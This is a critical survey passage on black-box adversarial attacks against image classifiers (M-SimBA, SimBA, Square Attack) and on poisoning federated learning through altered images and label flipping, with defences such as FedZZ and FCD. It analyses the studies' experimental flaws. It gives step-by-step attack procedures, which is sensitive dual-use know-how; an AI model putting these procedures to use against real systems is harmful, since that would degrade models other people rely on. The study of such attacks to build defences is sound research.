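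The success rate was the share of altered images that the target misclassified. The main advantage claimed for M-SimBA is speed, since it reached a high success rate in fewer iterations than SimBA. T-PGD did very well with small steps but worst of the three with large ones. All three did worse as the step size grew, which the paper attributes to overshooting. At larger step sizes, SimBA and M-SimBA reached about the same success rate, but SimBA took more iterations.

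It is hard to say how much faster M-SimBA is than SimBA, because the paper presents its results as curves, without a table of success rates or query counts. It also counts iterations, and an iteration of either search can take one or two queries, so a saving in iterations may not be the same saving in queries. The results all come from one dataset and one target network.

The lack of a perturbation budget is a more serious problem. The text sets no limit on the total change to an image and does not report how large the changes were. Its $\epsilon$ is only the size of a single step. A search that makes bigger changes will usually succeed sooner, so M-SimBA's lead could come partly from altering the images more. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the average length of the change along with the query count.

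Kumar, Vishnu and colleagues also examined two images in detail. In one, M-SimBA reduced the true class's probability to almost zero, lower than the other attacks did. A search that stops at the first wrong prediction would normally leave the true class only slightly less probable than the predicted class, so this suggests that M-SimBA either took large steps or continued after it had succeeded. In the other image, M-SimBA spread the probability more evenly over the wrong classes than the other attacks did. The researchers count this as an advantage, but it is odd for a method designed to raise one wrong class above the rest. Two images are too few to tell whether this result is typical.

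The paper's first figure describes changes to training data, but the experiment altered images shown to an already trained network, which is evasion rather than poisoning. To use this attack on a car, an attacker would also need the network's probabilities for a long series of slightly different images. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign can't get these from passing cars, so they would need direct access to the classifier or a copy of it.

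### Tests of 2025 and 2026

Tariolle and Yger (2026) provide better evidence for M-SimBA's central idea in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, which tests a very similar rule. They argue that because SimBA accepts steps regardless of which wrong class gains, it moves from one to another and wastes queries on classes it later abandons, a problem they call "class drift". Their remedy runs SimBA as usual for a few steps, then locks onto the leading wrong class and keeps only steps that raise that class's score.

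The experiments used five ImageNet classifiers, with 100 images each and at most 10,000 iterations. No colour value could change by more than 8/255, or about 3% of its range.

| Classifier | SimBA | SimBA locked onto the leading wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77% | 78% |
| ResNet-18 | 85% | 90% |
| VGG-16 | 84% | 85% |
| ResNet-50 | 43% | 70% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% | 52% |

The gain was large on ResNet-50 and small elsewhere. In a further test on ResNet-50, Tariolle and Yger skipped the first few steps and targeted the most probable wrong class for the clean image, which is in effect M-SimBA with the target class fixed at the start. This succeeded on 79% of images, against 80% with the first few steps included. Choosing the class earlier hardly changed the result because SimBA's small early steps never changed which wrong class was most probable. Which class the attacker chooses matters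 a great deal, since aiming at a random wrong class succeeded on only 14% of images.

These results make it plausible that M-SimBA is faster than SimBA, but the benefit may be smaller for traffic signs than the results suggest. Probability can spread over 1,000 classes in ImageNet but only 43 in GTSRB, and Tariolle and Yger expect a smaller gain with fewer classes. They also found no gain on two classifiers trained to resist misleading inputs, where SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of images with or without a fixed class. On those classifiers, the attack usually succeeded within 100 iterations or not at all.

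In the same table, plain SimBA succeeded on 43% of images against ResNet-50, compared with 98.6% in 2019. The two experiments differ in several ways, but the main reason for the lower rate is probably the strict limit on how much each colour value can change. In 2019, a single step could change a colour value by 0.2.

Attacks that use the whole margin seem to make M-SimBA's rule unnecessary. Square Attack, which adds coloured squares at random places, normally uses the margin. When Tariolle and Yger limited it to tracking the correct class, it succeeded on 85.0% of images against ResNet-50. Locking onto a wrong class raised that to 98.0%, but the ordinary version reached 98.7% and gained nothing from locking on. They point out that the margin requires the network's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, which an attacker may not see. But the difference between two logits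 equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so an attacker who can run M-SimBA and also sees the probability of the correct class can compute the margin.

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) uses the same logarithm. Its attack, RIBA, learns during the search which changes are likely to work. The paper compares RIBA with SimBA and Square Attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, again with a limit of 8/255 per colour value.

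| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |

On these small images, SimBA needs more queries than Square Attack, but still few. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where Krone and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05. Against the classifier Inception-v3, SimBA succeeded on 84.8% of images with an average of 1,567 queries, and Square Attack on 99.6% with 221. The averages leave out failed attempts, so they understate SimBA's disadvantage, because it failed more often. In *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026), which compares groups of users with lone attackers, the lone attacker was also stronger with Square Attack than with SimBA. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still describes SimBA as a strong baseline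 among black-box attacks, but as of 2026, beating SimBA alone does not mean beating the best attack available.

SimBA's misleading images also tend to fail on other classifiers or after simple processing. In *DP-TRAE*, Du, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran SimBA against the classifier DenseNet-121, and it succeeded on 94.6% of images. When they showed the same altered images to nine other classifiers, none misclassified more than 1.7% of them. JPEG compression before classification cut the attack's success rate to 20.3%, and enhancing the images with a super-resolution program cut it to 2.7%.

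Du and colleagues say the transfer is poor because such searches don't exploit features that different models share. Another likely reason is that SimBA stops as soon as the prediction changes, so the altered image is only just past one classifier's decision boundary. M-SimBA would have the same weakness if it stopped there too. Two copies of a model that have trained separately for only a short time, such as a client's local model and the global model it started from, are much more alike than DenseNet-121 and the other nine classifiers. A misleading image would therefore probably transfer between such copies far more often.

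## M-SimBA used against federated learning

Kumar, Mohan and Machiry used M-SimBA to poison federated learning by having malicious clients train on the misleading images it produces. In their 2024 paper, they propose a defence called FedZZ and test it mainly against M-SimBA.

### From a misleading image to a poisoned update

The attacker repeats these steps throughout training.

1. The server sends out a combined model, and the malicious client's training program starts its local model from it.
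2. The attacker takes one image from each batch of 64.
3. It runs M-SimBA on the image, querying the local model, until the local model gets the image wrong.
4. The attacker puts the altered image into the client's training data.
5. The normal training program goes through this data five times and sends its update to the server, which weights it like any other client's.

Kumar and colleagues poisoned only one image per batch so that the malicious updates would look much like honest ones. They expected heavier poisoning to make the updates easier for FedZZ to detect, and left testing other amounts to future work.

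On a real phone, an attacker who controls only the data couldn't ensure that each batch contained exactly one altered image, because training programs normally shuffle the data. The attacker could instead alter one image in 64, for an average of one per batch.

The poison is probably weak early in training. In Kumar and colleagues' diagram of the attack, the search ends at the first misclassification, and a barely trained model misclassifies most images anyway. The early poison would therefore be ordinary images with a single random pattern added. Random noise does little harm. When Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) added it to all the CIFAR-10 training images in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, accuracy fell only from 94.56% to 90.52%.

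### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs to be able to edit the training data during training and query the local model with any image. It doesn't need to know the aggregation rule, the other clients' data or updates, the server's test images, or the model's architecture. It can't read the local model's parameters, change the training program, or interfere with messages to the server.

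That second requirement is substantial. The experiment used 80% of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images for training, so 40 clients with equal shares would each hold 1,200 images, or about 19 batches. In a CIFAR-10 test by Krone and colleagues, SimBA needed an average of 233 queries per image. If M-SimBA needed about as many, 19 images in each of 300 rounds would take about 1.3 million queries on each malicious client. The paper sets no limit on queries. A device that limited queries would stop the attack or slow it greatly.

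"Nobox" is a misleading name for this attacker, and "black-box with queries" would be better, because the local model starts each round as a copy of the global model. Queries made before local training return the global model's predictions, and later queries return the predictions of that copy after five passes over one client's data.

The term "nobox" fits a little better when FedZZ is running, because the server then divides the clients into groups and sends each client the average of another group's updates instead of the global model. With ten groups, that average comes from only four clients. The attacker therefore never queries the global model, although the averaged model it queries comes from the same training process and probably makes many of the same mistakes.

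### Accuracy without a defence

The experiment used 40 clients, a ResNet-18 classifier and 300 training rounds. Besides CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues used EMNIST, which contains handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes. The data was moderately non-IID. The table compares the global model's accuracy on unaltered test images under plain FedAvg with its accuracy when the server has been given the identities of the malicious clients and excludes them. The second column assumes that all clients hold equal amounts of data.

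| Malicious clients | Altered share of all training images | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, attackers excluded | EMNIST, attacked | EMNIST, attackers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.54% | 94.54% | 87.96% | 87.96% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 79.93% | 93.44% | 84.16% | 87.07% |
| 8 (20%) | 0.31% | 73.83% | 93.36% | 72.86% | 87.61% |
| 12 (30%) | 0.47% | 69.26% | 93.18% | 73.49% | 87.20% |
| 16 (40%) | 0.63% | 37.18% | 93.27% | 47.38% | 86.89% |
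| 20 (50%) | 0.78% | 10.78% | 94.48% | 23.45% | 86.63% |

When half the clients are malicious, the CIFAR-10 model does about as well as random guessing among ten classes. Excluding those clients leaves accuracy at 94.48%, so the absence of their data can't explain the drop.

The doses are remarkably small. One client in 40 that alters one image in 64 contributes

$$\frac{1}{40}\times\frac{1}{64}=\frac{1}{2560}\approx 0.04\%$$

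of all training images. That is about 19 of the 48,000 CIFAR-10 images in each pass over the data, and they cost the model 14.6 percentage points. Even with 20 malicious clients, more than 99% of the training images are unaltered.

Accuracy also falls unevenly as malicious clients are added. On CIFAR-10, the first lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, and the next seven together lowered it by only 6.1 more. On EMNIST, the first lowered it by 3.8 points and the next seven by another 11.3. The first attacker on CIFAR-10 may have held an unusually large share of the data, and therefore had more weight in the average. Even a client with a tenth of all the data would have altered only 0.16% of the images. The researchers attacked five different clients in turn, but they don't specify whether the single-client figure in their table averages all five.

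Each figure is the average of five runs, but the table doesn't show how much the runs differed. As a rough guide, the results with the attackers excluded vary by about one point, with no clear relation to the number of clients excluded. The small rise on EMNIST between 20% and 30% malicious clients is therefore probably noise, but a drop of 14.6 points is much too large to be noise.

### Which label the altered image carries

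Kumar and colleagues do not specify which label the attacker gives the altered training images. If the original image shows a horse and the local model classifies the altered version as a cat, the attacker could keep the label "horse", change it to "cat", or choose another label. The paper's diagram contains both words, but they could be either training labels or predictions. Kumar and colleagues describe the attack as adding noise and treat label flipping as a separate attack, so the original label seems more likely.

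The label affects how strongly the image influences training. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, training pushes up the score of the labelled class with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives that class. Late in training, 63 unaltered images might each have $p=0.99$, for a combined strength of $63\times0.01=0.63$. If the model gives the altered image a probability of 0.3 for "horse" and 0.6 for "cat", labelling it "horse" gives a strength of 0.7, slightly more than the 63 unaltered images combined, while labelling it "cat" gives 0.4.

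One image in 64 can therefore have a disproportionately large effect on the model. But the effect weakens as the model learns the altered image, and a large effect isn't necessarily harmful. If the altered image shows a horse and is labelled "horse", the model learns to recognise a horse despite the misleading pattern. Defenders try to achieve the same result with adversarial training, in which they repeatedly create misleading images for the current model and train it on them with the correct labels.

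Altered training images can severely reduce a model's accuracy even when their labels are correct. Fowl and colleagues altered every training image in CIFAR-10, changing no colour value by more than 8/255, and kept the original labels. They computed the changes using the gradients of a model already trained on clean data. A new ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached 6.25% accuracy on clean images, compared with 94.56% after normal training. They attribute this to the changes adding features of a wrong class, which makes training on these images much like training on mislabelled ones. When they replaced the original labels with the wrong classes that the first model predicted, a model trained on the altered images did almost as well as one trained on clean images.

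These results do not explain the FedZZ figures, because Fowl and colleagues altered all the data, whereas a single FedZZ attacker altered about one image in 2,560. When Fowl and colleagues poisoned only part of the data, the model did about as well as one trained on the clean data alone. On that evidence, 19 altered images should barely affect accuracy on CIFAR-10. At worst, they would act like 19 wrong labels among 48,000. If the attacker used the predicted class as the label, they should do even less damage.

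Fowl and colleagues also point out that their images were fixed before training, while adversarial training keeps updating its images. The FedZZ attacker updates its images too, so if it keeps the correct labels, its procedure is closer to adversarial training than to the poisoning in the 2021 experiment.

A targeted attack can do harm with very few correctly labelled images. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), the attacker alters training images so that the network's internal representation of them matches that of one chosen test image. The network then misclassifies the chosen image but performs as well as before on others. The paper also compares this poisoning to adversarial training, and finds that the poisoned network became more resistant to some misleading inputs. These results make it plausible that a few such images could cause one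 particular error, but not that they could greatly reduce overall accuracy.

The best comparison is Kumar, Mitra and Mohan's own 2024 study, described below, in which they tested adversarial training as a defence by having every client add one misleading image to each training batch. The batch size was again 64, so each client used about the same proportion of misleading images as a FedZZ attacker. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell from 82.14% to 78.12% when all clients had equal amounts of data, and from 81.54% to 75.43% when their data differed. On German traffic signs, it rose by about one point. In the FedZZ experiment, accuracy on CIFAR-10 reportedly fell by about 84 points when only half the clients trained on such images.

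The experiments differ in the number of clients, the length of training and the starting accuracy. The images in the defence experiment were also created only once, whereas the FedZZ attacker renews them. These differences seem too small to explain why the loss was 84 points in the FedZZ experiment and four to six in the other. The poisoned images in the FedZZ experiment probably had different labels or much larger changes, or the program did something the paper does not describe.

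### What a replication would have to check

The paper lists a public code repository, which may show which labels the attack used. A replication should then run the attack with the original label, with the predicted class, and with a random wrong label. If only the random label did serious damage, label flipping rather than M-SimBA would explain the attack's success.

It should also measure how much each image changed, because the paper gives no limit on the size of the change. An image file can store only a fixed range of colour values, but a simulation that adds patterns to images in memory can exceed that range unless the program clips the values. An attacker who can only edit image files could not reproduce those out-of-range images.

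Values outside the normal range could do unusual damage to a ResNet-18. The network contains batch-normalisation layers, which rescale its internal values using their mean and variance over a batch. These layers also keep running averages of both for later predictions, and federated-learning programs often average these statistics across clients along with the parameters. Suppose a layer's values normally have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but one image in each batch of 64 produces a value of 100. The variance in the batch rises to about 155. If that becomes one client's running average and the other 39 clients report 1, the global average is

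$$\frac{39\times1+155}{40}\approx4.9$$

The global model would then shrink that layer's values to less than half their proper size. One altered image per batch could therefore influence the whole network, much as a client that fabricates its update can. There is no evidence that this happened in the FedZZ experiment, but a replication could easily rule it out by recording the range of values and trying a network without batch normalisation.

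Two controls would show how much M-SimBA itself contributes. In one, the malicious clients would add random patterns of the same size as M-SimBA's. In the other, they would train on the original images in the same positions, which should bring accuracy back to about 94.5%. A replication should also report how much data each attacked client held and the result of every run. The published collapse in accuracy with half the clients malicious is a reason to repeat the experiment, but not good evidence that so few altered images can ruin a shared model.

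### M-SimBA against a finished model

Kumar, Mitra and Mohan presented their study at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2024. In the study, all the clients are honest, and the attacker uses M-SimBA to alter test images at the server after training. This is an ordinary evasion attack, because nobody trains on the altered images, though the researchers call it "evasion data poisoning". If the attacker stops altering images, accuracy returns to normal.

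The study describes the attacker as an "honest-but-curious" central server, which usually means one that follows the rules but tries to learn private information from what it receives. Here the server also tampers with the test images, so it isn't following the rules. Kumar, Mitra and Mohan also say that the attacker has no access to the clients' data, their updates, the aggregation algorithm or the defence's secret key. But the server combines the updates and creates that key, so the attacker can't be the server as a whole. The description better fits an intruder who can only change the server's test images and query the finished model.

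The defence is called Federated Cryptography Defense (FCD), and its key is a random ordering of the rows of an image.

1. The server creates the key and shares it with all the clients.
2. Each client swaps the rows and columns of its images and then reorders the rows according to the key.
3. The client trains on the scrambled images. An extra term in the loss pushes its predictions towards those of a model it trained earlier on the normal images.
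4. The server scrambles the test images in the same way before giving them to the global model.

Kumar, Mitra and Mohan describe this as homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. FCD is much simpler. It rearranges the pixels without changing their values, and the model learns to recognise the scrambled images directly.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when M-SimBA was applied to 30%, 50% or 100% of the test images, for clients with equal amounts of data. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic-sign images.

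| Dataset and clients | No defence, 30% | 50% | 100% | FCD, 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, 3 clients | 49.55 | 50.05 | 53.25 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| GTSRB, 25 clients | 79.55 | 79.95 | 81.55 | 6.62 | 7.92 | 9.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 40 of 100 clients per round | 27.37 | 32.82 | 58.53 | 10.81 | 11.95 | 13.04 |
| EMNIST, 100 of 10,000 clients per round | 22.10 | 39.76 | 58.17 | 10.44 | 12.47 | 12.96 |

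Some of these figures can't be right as the study defines them. If the attacker alters 30% of the test images and the model stays the same, accuracy can fall by at most 30 points, even if the model gets every altered image wrong. Yet the table shows losses of 49.55 and 79.55 points on GTSRB. Those rows may give accuracy on the altered images alone, which would also explain why the loss hardly depends on how many images the attacker altered. The undefended CIFAR-10 and EMNIST losses do grow with the share of altered images, as they should if accuracy covers the whole test set. Readers therefore can't safely compare losses across datasets.

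FCD reduces the loss in every row of the table. It lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 82.14% to 77.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.26% to 85.56% on EMNIST, but raises it from 96.35% to 97.72% on GTSRB.

It is less clear that FCD would stop an attacker who uses M-SimBA properly. An image 150 pixels high has about $10^{262}$ possible row orders, so the attacker couldn't guess the key, but M-SimBA doesn't require it, because the scrambling is just another hidden part of the classifier. If the attacker submits normal images to the complete system, the system scrambles them and returns the model's probabilities. Changing one pixel of the normal image makes the same change to one pixel of the scrambled image, so the attacker can still see whether the most confused class became more probable and keep or reject the change accordingly.

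The experiment may have tested a weaker attacker. In the study's pseudocode, M-SimBA queries the global model with unscrambled images and stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer. A model trained only on scrambled images would probably get most unscrambled images wrong immediately, so the search would end after adding a single random pattern, and FCD would only have to withstand random noise. If the researchers instead created the adversarial images by attacking an undefended model, the test shows only that those images don't transfer well to a model trained on scrambled ones. The paper discusses attackers who guess the key or combine gradients over several keys, but leaves both to future work. It doesn't consider an attacker who queries the complete system.

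The attacks in the two 2024 studies therefore need different defences. Krum and the median can't help against the attack on test images, because no client tampers with its update. FCD would do little to stop the poisoning attack in the FedZZ paper, because the server gives the key to every client, including malicious ones, and their training programs would scramble the poisoned images along with the rest.

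## Data poisoning by changing labels

In label flipping, a malicious client gives its training images wrong labels without changing the images themselves. Unlike M-SimBA, the attack needs no queries, and the attacker can finish it before training starts. Researchers already knew of label flipping in centrally trained models when Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, tested it on deep networks in federated learning.

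### Relabelling one class

In one version of the attack, the attacker chooses a source class and a target class, such as dogs and cats, and every malicious client relabels all its dog examples as cats. The attack is targeted because the attacker wants the global model to mistake dogs for cats but otherwise work normally. A malicious client doesn't need to know anything about the model, the aggregation rule or the other clients.

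The main experiment divided CIFAR-10 at random among 50 clients, so the data was IID. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients and took the plain mean of their parameters. The table shows the average drop, over ten runs, in recall for dogs, which is the share of dogs that the model recognises as dogs.

| Malicious clients | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
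| Recall lost for dogs (points) | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

With 40% of the clients malicious, the model recognised no dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so missing all of them should lower accuracy by about 6.9 points. The actual drop was 3.9 points, so recall for the other classes must have improved. Most of the gain was probably in cats, because a model that labels more images as cats also labels more real cats correctly.

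An attacker can't reliably pick the best pair of classes to relabel from the clean model's mistakes. Without an attack, the model misclassified 200 dogs as cats but only 16 airplanes as birds. Relabelling airplanes as birds still did more damage than relabelling dogs as cats in most of the settings, including a loss of 73 points when 40% of clients were malicious.

The timing of the attack matters more. When the malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered and usually ended up as good as an unpoisoned one. When they took part later, recall depended on which clients had trained most recently. In the runs with dogs and cats, final recall for dogs averaged 57.5% if the last round included a malicious client and 73.1% if it didn't. If five of 50 clients are malicious and each round draws five clients, about 42% of rounds include at least one malicious client, so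 the result of a single run depends partly on which clients are drawn for the last round.

An attacker can improve its devices' odds of being chosen for training by keeping them available. Google's Gboard, for example, trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, and few honest users have their phones plugged in during the day. In the simulations, attackers who controlled at least 10% of the clients and made them more likely to be chosen in late rounds could cut recall by more than 20 points.

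Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, attribute the recovery to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning when they train on something else. They add that poisoning usually needs several rounds to take effect, so an attacker can also start too late. In their report, the damage can last 30 to 50 rounds after poisoning stops, longer than Tolpegin and colleagues saw.

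### Flipping every label by a formula

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied untargeted label flipping by a nobox, offline attacker, in two versions. The simpler one, static label flipping (DPA-SLF), uses a formula from earlier work. If there are $C$ classes, numbered from 0 to $C-1$, and $C$ is even, an example with label $y$ gets the label

$$y'=C-1-y$$

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so label 3 (cat) becomes $10-1-3=6$ (frog), and frogs become cats. Airplanes swap with trucks, automobiles with ships, birds with horses, and deer with dogs. The attacker only needs to know how many classes there are and how the program numbers them.

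For an odd number of classes, the paper gives the rule $C-y$, which doesn't work for class 0. With five classes, label 0 would become 5, but the labels only go up to 4. The paper presumably has a separate rule for odd $C$ because $C-1-y$ would leave the middle class unchanged. Moving every label up by one, and the last label to 0, would avoid both problems. The error can't have affected the paper's results, because its three datasets all have an even number of classes (10, 62 and 100). Kumar and colleagues repeat the rule in the FedZZ paper, but their datasets also have even numbers of classes (10 and 62).

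### Choosing the least probable label

Dynamic label flipping (DPA-DLF) chooses a new label for each image separately.

1. The attacker trains a surrogate model on clean data, such as the original data of the clients it controls.
2. It runs each training image through the surrogate.
3. It gives the image the label that the surrogate finds least probable.

Suppose the surrogate gives these probabilities for a photograph of a cat:

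| Airplane | Automobile | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.080 | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

DPA-DLF labels the photograph "truck", the least probable class, while DPA-SLF labels it "frog" whatever the probabilities are. M-SimBA would instead alter the image to make "dog", the most confused class, more probable.

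"Dynamic" here means the new label depends on the image. The attacker doesn't update the labels during training, so the attack is still offline.

The idea behind DPA-DLF is to make the loss as large as possible. If the global model agreed with the surrogate, the cross-entropy loss on this photograph would be $-\ln 0.002\approx6.2$ with the label "truck", $-\ln 0.04\approx3.2$ with "frog", and 0.5 with "cat". But a larger loss doesn't necessarily move the model further. In a classifier with a single layer, the gradient for an image $x$ is $(p-t)x^\top$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $t$ has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. Changing the label moves that 1 to another position, which changes the gradient by a matrix of length

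$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\;\lVert x\rVert=\sqrt2\,\lVert x\rVert$$

This length is the same for every wrong label. The label affects the direction of the change, and the least probable class doesn't always give the most harmful direction. This may be why Shejwalkar and colleagues found that neither version was consistently better. The results depended on the dataset, so they tried both versions and, where appropriate, reported the more damaging one. A real attacker who has to set the labels before training would not know which version to choose.

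### The surrogate's data and architecture

DPA-DLF needs clean data and a guess at the global model's architecture. Getting enough clean data may be a serious obstacle. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 1,000 clients held 50 images each on average. An attacker with 0.1% of the clients, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning, would control one client and have about five images per class. A surrogate model trained on so few images would be poor, unless the attacker found similar images elsewhere.

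Shejwalkar and colleagues tested a wrong guess at the architecture on FEMNIST, a version of EMNIST that groups the characters by writer. The global model was LeNet, a small convolutional network. The attacker's surrogate was a different network, with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. DPA-DLF did less damage with this surrogate than with one that had the right architecture. The paper shows the difference only as curves, and only for this dataset and this substitute. Both networks are small and convolutional, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the attack would perform with a worse guess. An attacker who has no idea of the architecture can use DPA-SLF, which needs no surrogate.

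The surrogate in the FedZZ experiments was a ResNet-18, the same architecture as the global model. Kumar and colleagues describe it as a "normal FL model" trained on benign data. If they mean a model trained by ordinary federated learning with all the clients, it was much better than any model a nobox attacker could train alone, and their DPA-DLF results apply to an unusually well-informed attacker.

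### Adding more mislabelled data

A malicious client can also create new examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues pooled the data of all the malicious clients, flipped the labels, and made more examples by adding random noise to the originals. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, each malicious client had 50,000 examples, a thousand times the average for an honest client.

More data makes a client's update larger, because the client takes more training steps. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, clients used batches of 8 and went through their data twice. An honest client with 50 images takes 14 steps per round, while a malicious one with 50,000 takes 12,500 and ends up much further from the global model. If the server also weights clients by the amount of data, the malicious client's influence increases further.

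The effect on the global model was much smaller than these figures suggest. Shejwalkar and colleagues increased the size of the poisoned dataset from the honest average to 10,000 times that average, and the damage rose only slightly. On CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, the damage was negligible even at 1,000 times the average when no more than 1% of clients were malicious. With plain averaging, the effect depended on the dataset. They conclude that capping the amount of data per client is an effective defence. A data poisoner couldn't remove the cap, because data poisoners don't control the training program that would enforce it.

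The effect was small partly because the server rarely picked a malicious client. With 1% of clients malicious and 25 chosen per round, about 78% of rounds include none, and the model can recover during those rounds. The paper also measures damage by comparing the highest accuracy the model reached in any round with and without the attack, which hides temporary drops. An attack that ruined the model only in the last round would appear harmless. This measure is reasonable if the server tests every version and keeps the best one, but otherwise it understates the damage.

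Adding poisoned data makes the attack fail against Multi-Krum, an aggregation rule that applies Krum repeatedly to select several updates and then averages them. On FEMNIST, where honest clients each held about 24 examples, Multi-Krum selected most of the poisoned updates when each came from about ten examples, but discarded most of them when the poisoned dataset was even slightly larger than the honest average. The attacker therefore has to use little data, and must know or guess that the server uses such a rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues tried poisoned datasets from half to three times the honest average, testing each size ten times, and reported the most damaging result. An attacker who sees neither the global model nor the honest updates could only estimate which size would do the most damage.

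### How much harm wrong labels can do

A calculation suggests that label flipping should fail unless about half the labels in a class are flipped. Suppose a single model were trained on everyone's pooled data, and a share $\alpha$ of the cat pictures were labeled "frog". For a picture that is clearly a cat, the loss is lowest when the model gives "cat" a probability of $1-\alpha$ and "frog" a probability of $\alpha$. The model still classifies the picture as a cat as long as $\alpha$ is below one half.

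Federated learning can do worse than this. Tolpegin and colleagues found that the model stopped recognising dogs when 40% of clients were malicious. This is partly due to chance, because at that level most of the five chosen clients are malicious in about 31% of rounds. Another likely reason is that a malicious client has no images labelled "dog". Its local training therefore lowers the score for "dog" on every image, and averaging carries some of that reduction into the global model.

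Still, wrong labels can't produce arbitrary updates. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) assume that a poisoned client's gradient stays within a fixed distance of the true one, and prove that this holds for softmax regression, the single-layer classifier described above. Under this assumption, the plain mean can be safer than rules designed to resist attackers when honest clients have very different data, because those rules discard or shrink honest updates, which can reduce accuracy more than the wrong labels do.

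The proof assumes that all clients hold the same number of examples and compute one gradient per round, so it doesn't cover a client that invents 50,000 examples and takes thousands of steps before it sends its update.

### Choosing labels with the model in view

An attacker who can read the global model can choose its labels better. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the best choice for a single training step in softmax regression with plain averaging. Each round, the attacker chooses labels that make the poisoned gradient point as far away as possible from the gradient that clean data would give.

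1. For each image $x$ that it controls, it computes $\langle g_c,x\rangle$ for every class. A high value means that honest training is about to lower the score of class $c$ on this image.
2. It finds the class $c^*$ with the highest value.
3. It computes the gain from changing the correct label $y$ to $c^*$, which is $\langle g_{c^*},x\rangle-\langle g_y,x\rangle$.
4. It flips the labels with the largest gains until it has used up its allowance of flips.

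Suppose the values for a picture of a cat are −0.3 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.05 for "truck". Honest training is about to raise "cat" and lower "dog", so the attacker labels the picture "dog", for a gain of 0.5. The label "truck" would gain only 0.35, but DPA-DLF would choose it if "truck" were the least probable class.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that these flips did substantially more damage than the same number of random flips, and that changing only 5% of all labels this way could seriously harm a model. They did not design the attack for the median or the trimmed mean, but it was nearly as effective against them as an established attack that manipulates updates directly. They also found that an attacker can gain more from controlling more images than from flipping a larger share of them. An attacker who controls 10% of the data and flips half of it changes as many labels as one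 who controls 5% and flips all of it, but has more images to choose from.

The proof covers one step at a time, so the label choices may not be the best over a whole training run. The attacker also needs to know the current model and the clean gradient, including the part from honest clients. A client with this information could usually manipulate its update too. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi give the example of workers who label a fixed set of images and control only the labels, but such workers would not normally see gradients either. For an attacker with less access, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest a surrogate model trained on the attacker's own data.

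| Attack | New label | What the attacker needs besides its own data | When it sets the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source to target | One chosen class | Nothing | Before training |
| DPA-SLF | $C-1-y$ for even $C$ | The number and order of the classes | Before training |
| DPA-DLF | The surrogate's least probable class | Enough clean data for a surrogate and a guess at the architecture | Before training |
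| Optimised flipping | The class that honest training would lower most | The global model and the clean gradient | Every round |

### Label flipping compared with M-SimBA

Kumar and colleagues ran DPA-SLF in the same setting as M-SimBA. The table shows the global model's accuracy under plain FedAvg and when the server excludes the malicious clients.

| Dataset and malicious clients | Attackers excluded | DPA-SLF | M-SimBA |
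|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one | 93.44% | 82.03% | 79.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 30% | 93.18% | 76.27% | 69.26% |
| EMNIST, one | 87.07% | 84.76% | 84.16% |
| EMNIST, 30% | 87.20% | 79.68% | 73.49% |

M-SimBA did more damage in every row, although the differences with one attacker are small. Kumar and colleagues report that it also beat DPA-DLF when the server had no defence.

The label-flipping clients changed every label because Kumar and colleagues had found label-flipping attacks weak. The M-SimBA clients altered one image in each batch of 64. If all clients held equal shares of CIFAR-10, each label-flipping client mislabelled 1,200 images and each M-SimBA client altered about 19. M-SimBA's lead therefore can't come from poisoning more images.

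The comparison doesn't show that altering an image is more harmful than changing its label. The M-SimBA images may have carried wrong labels too, since the paper doesn't specify their labels, and it sets no limit on how much the images changed. The M-SimBA attacker could also query the local model and renew its images throughout training, while the label flipper fixed its data at the start. This wasn't the strongest form of label flipping either, because the clients didn't invent extra examples as Shejwalkar and colleagues' attackers did. A fairer test would compare flipping one label per batch with using one M-SimBA image per batch whose label and size of change are known.

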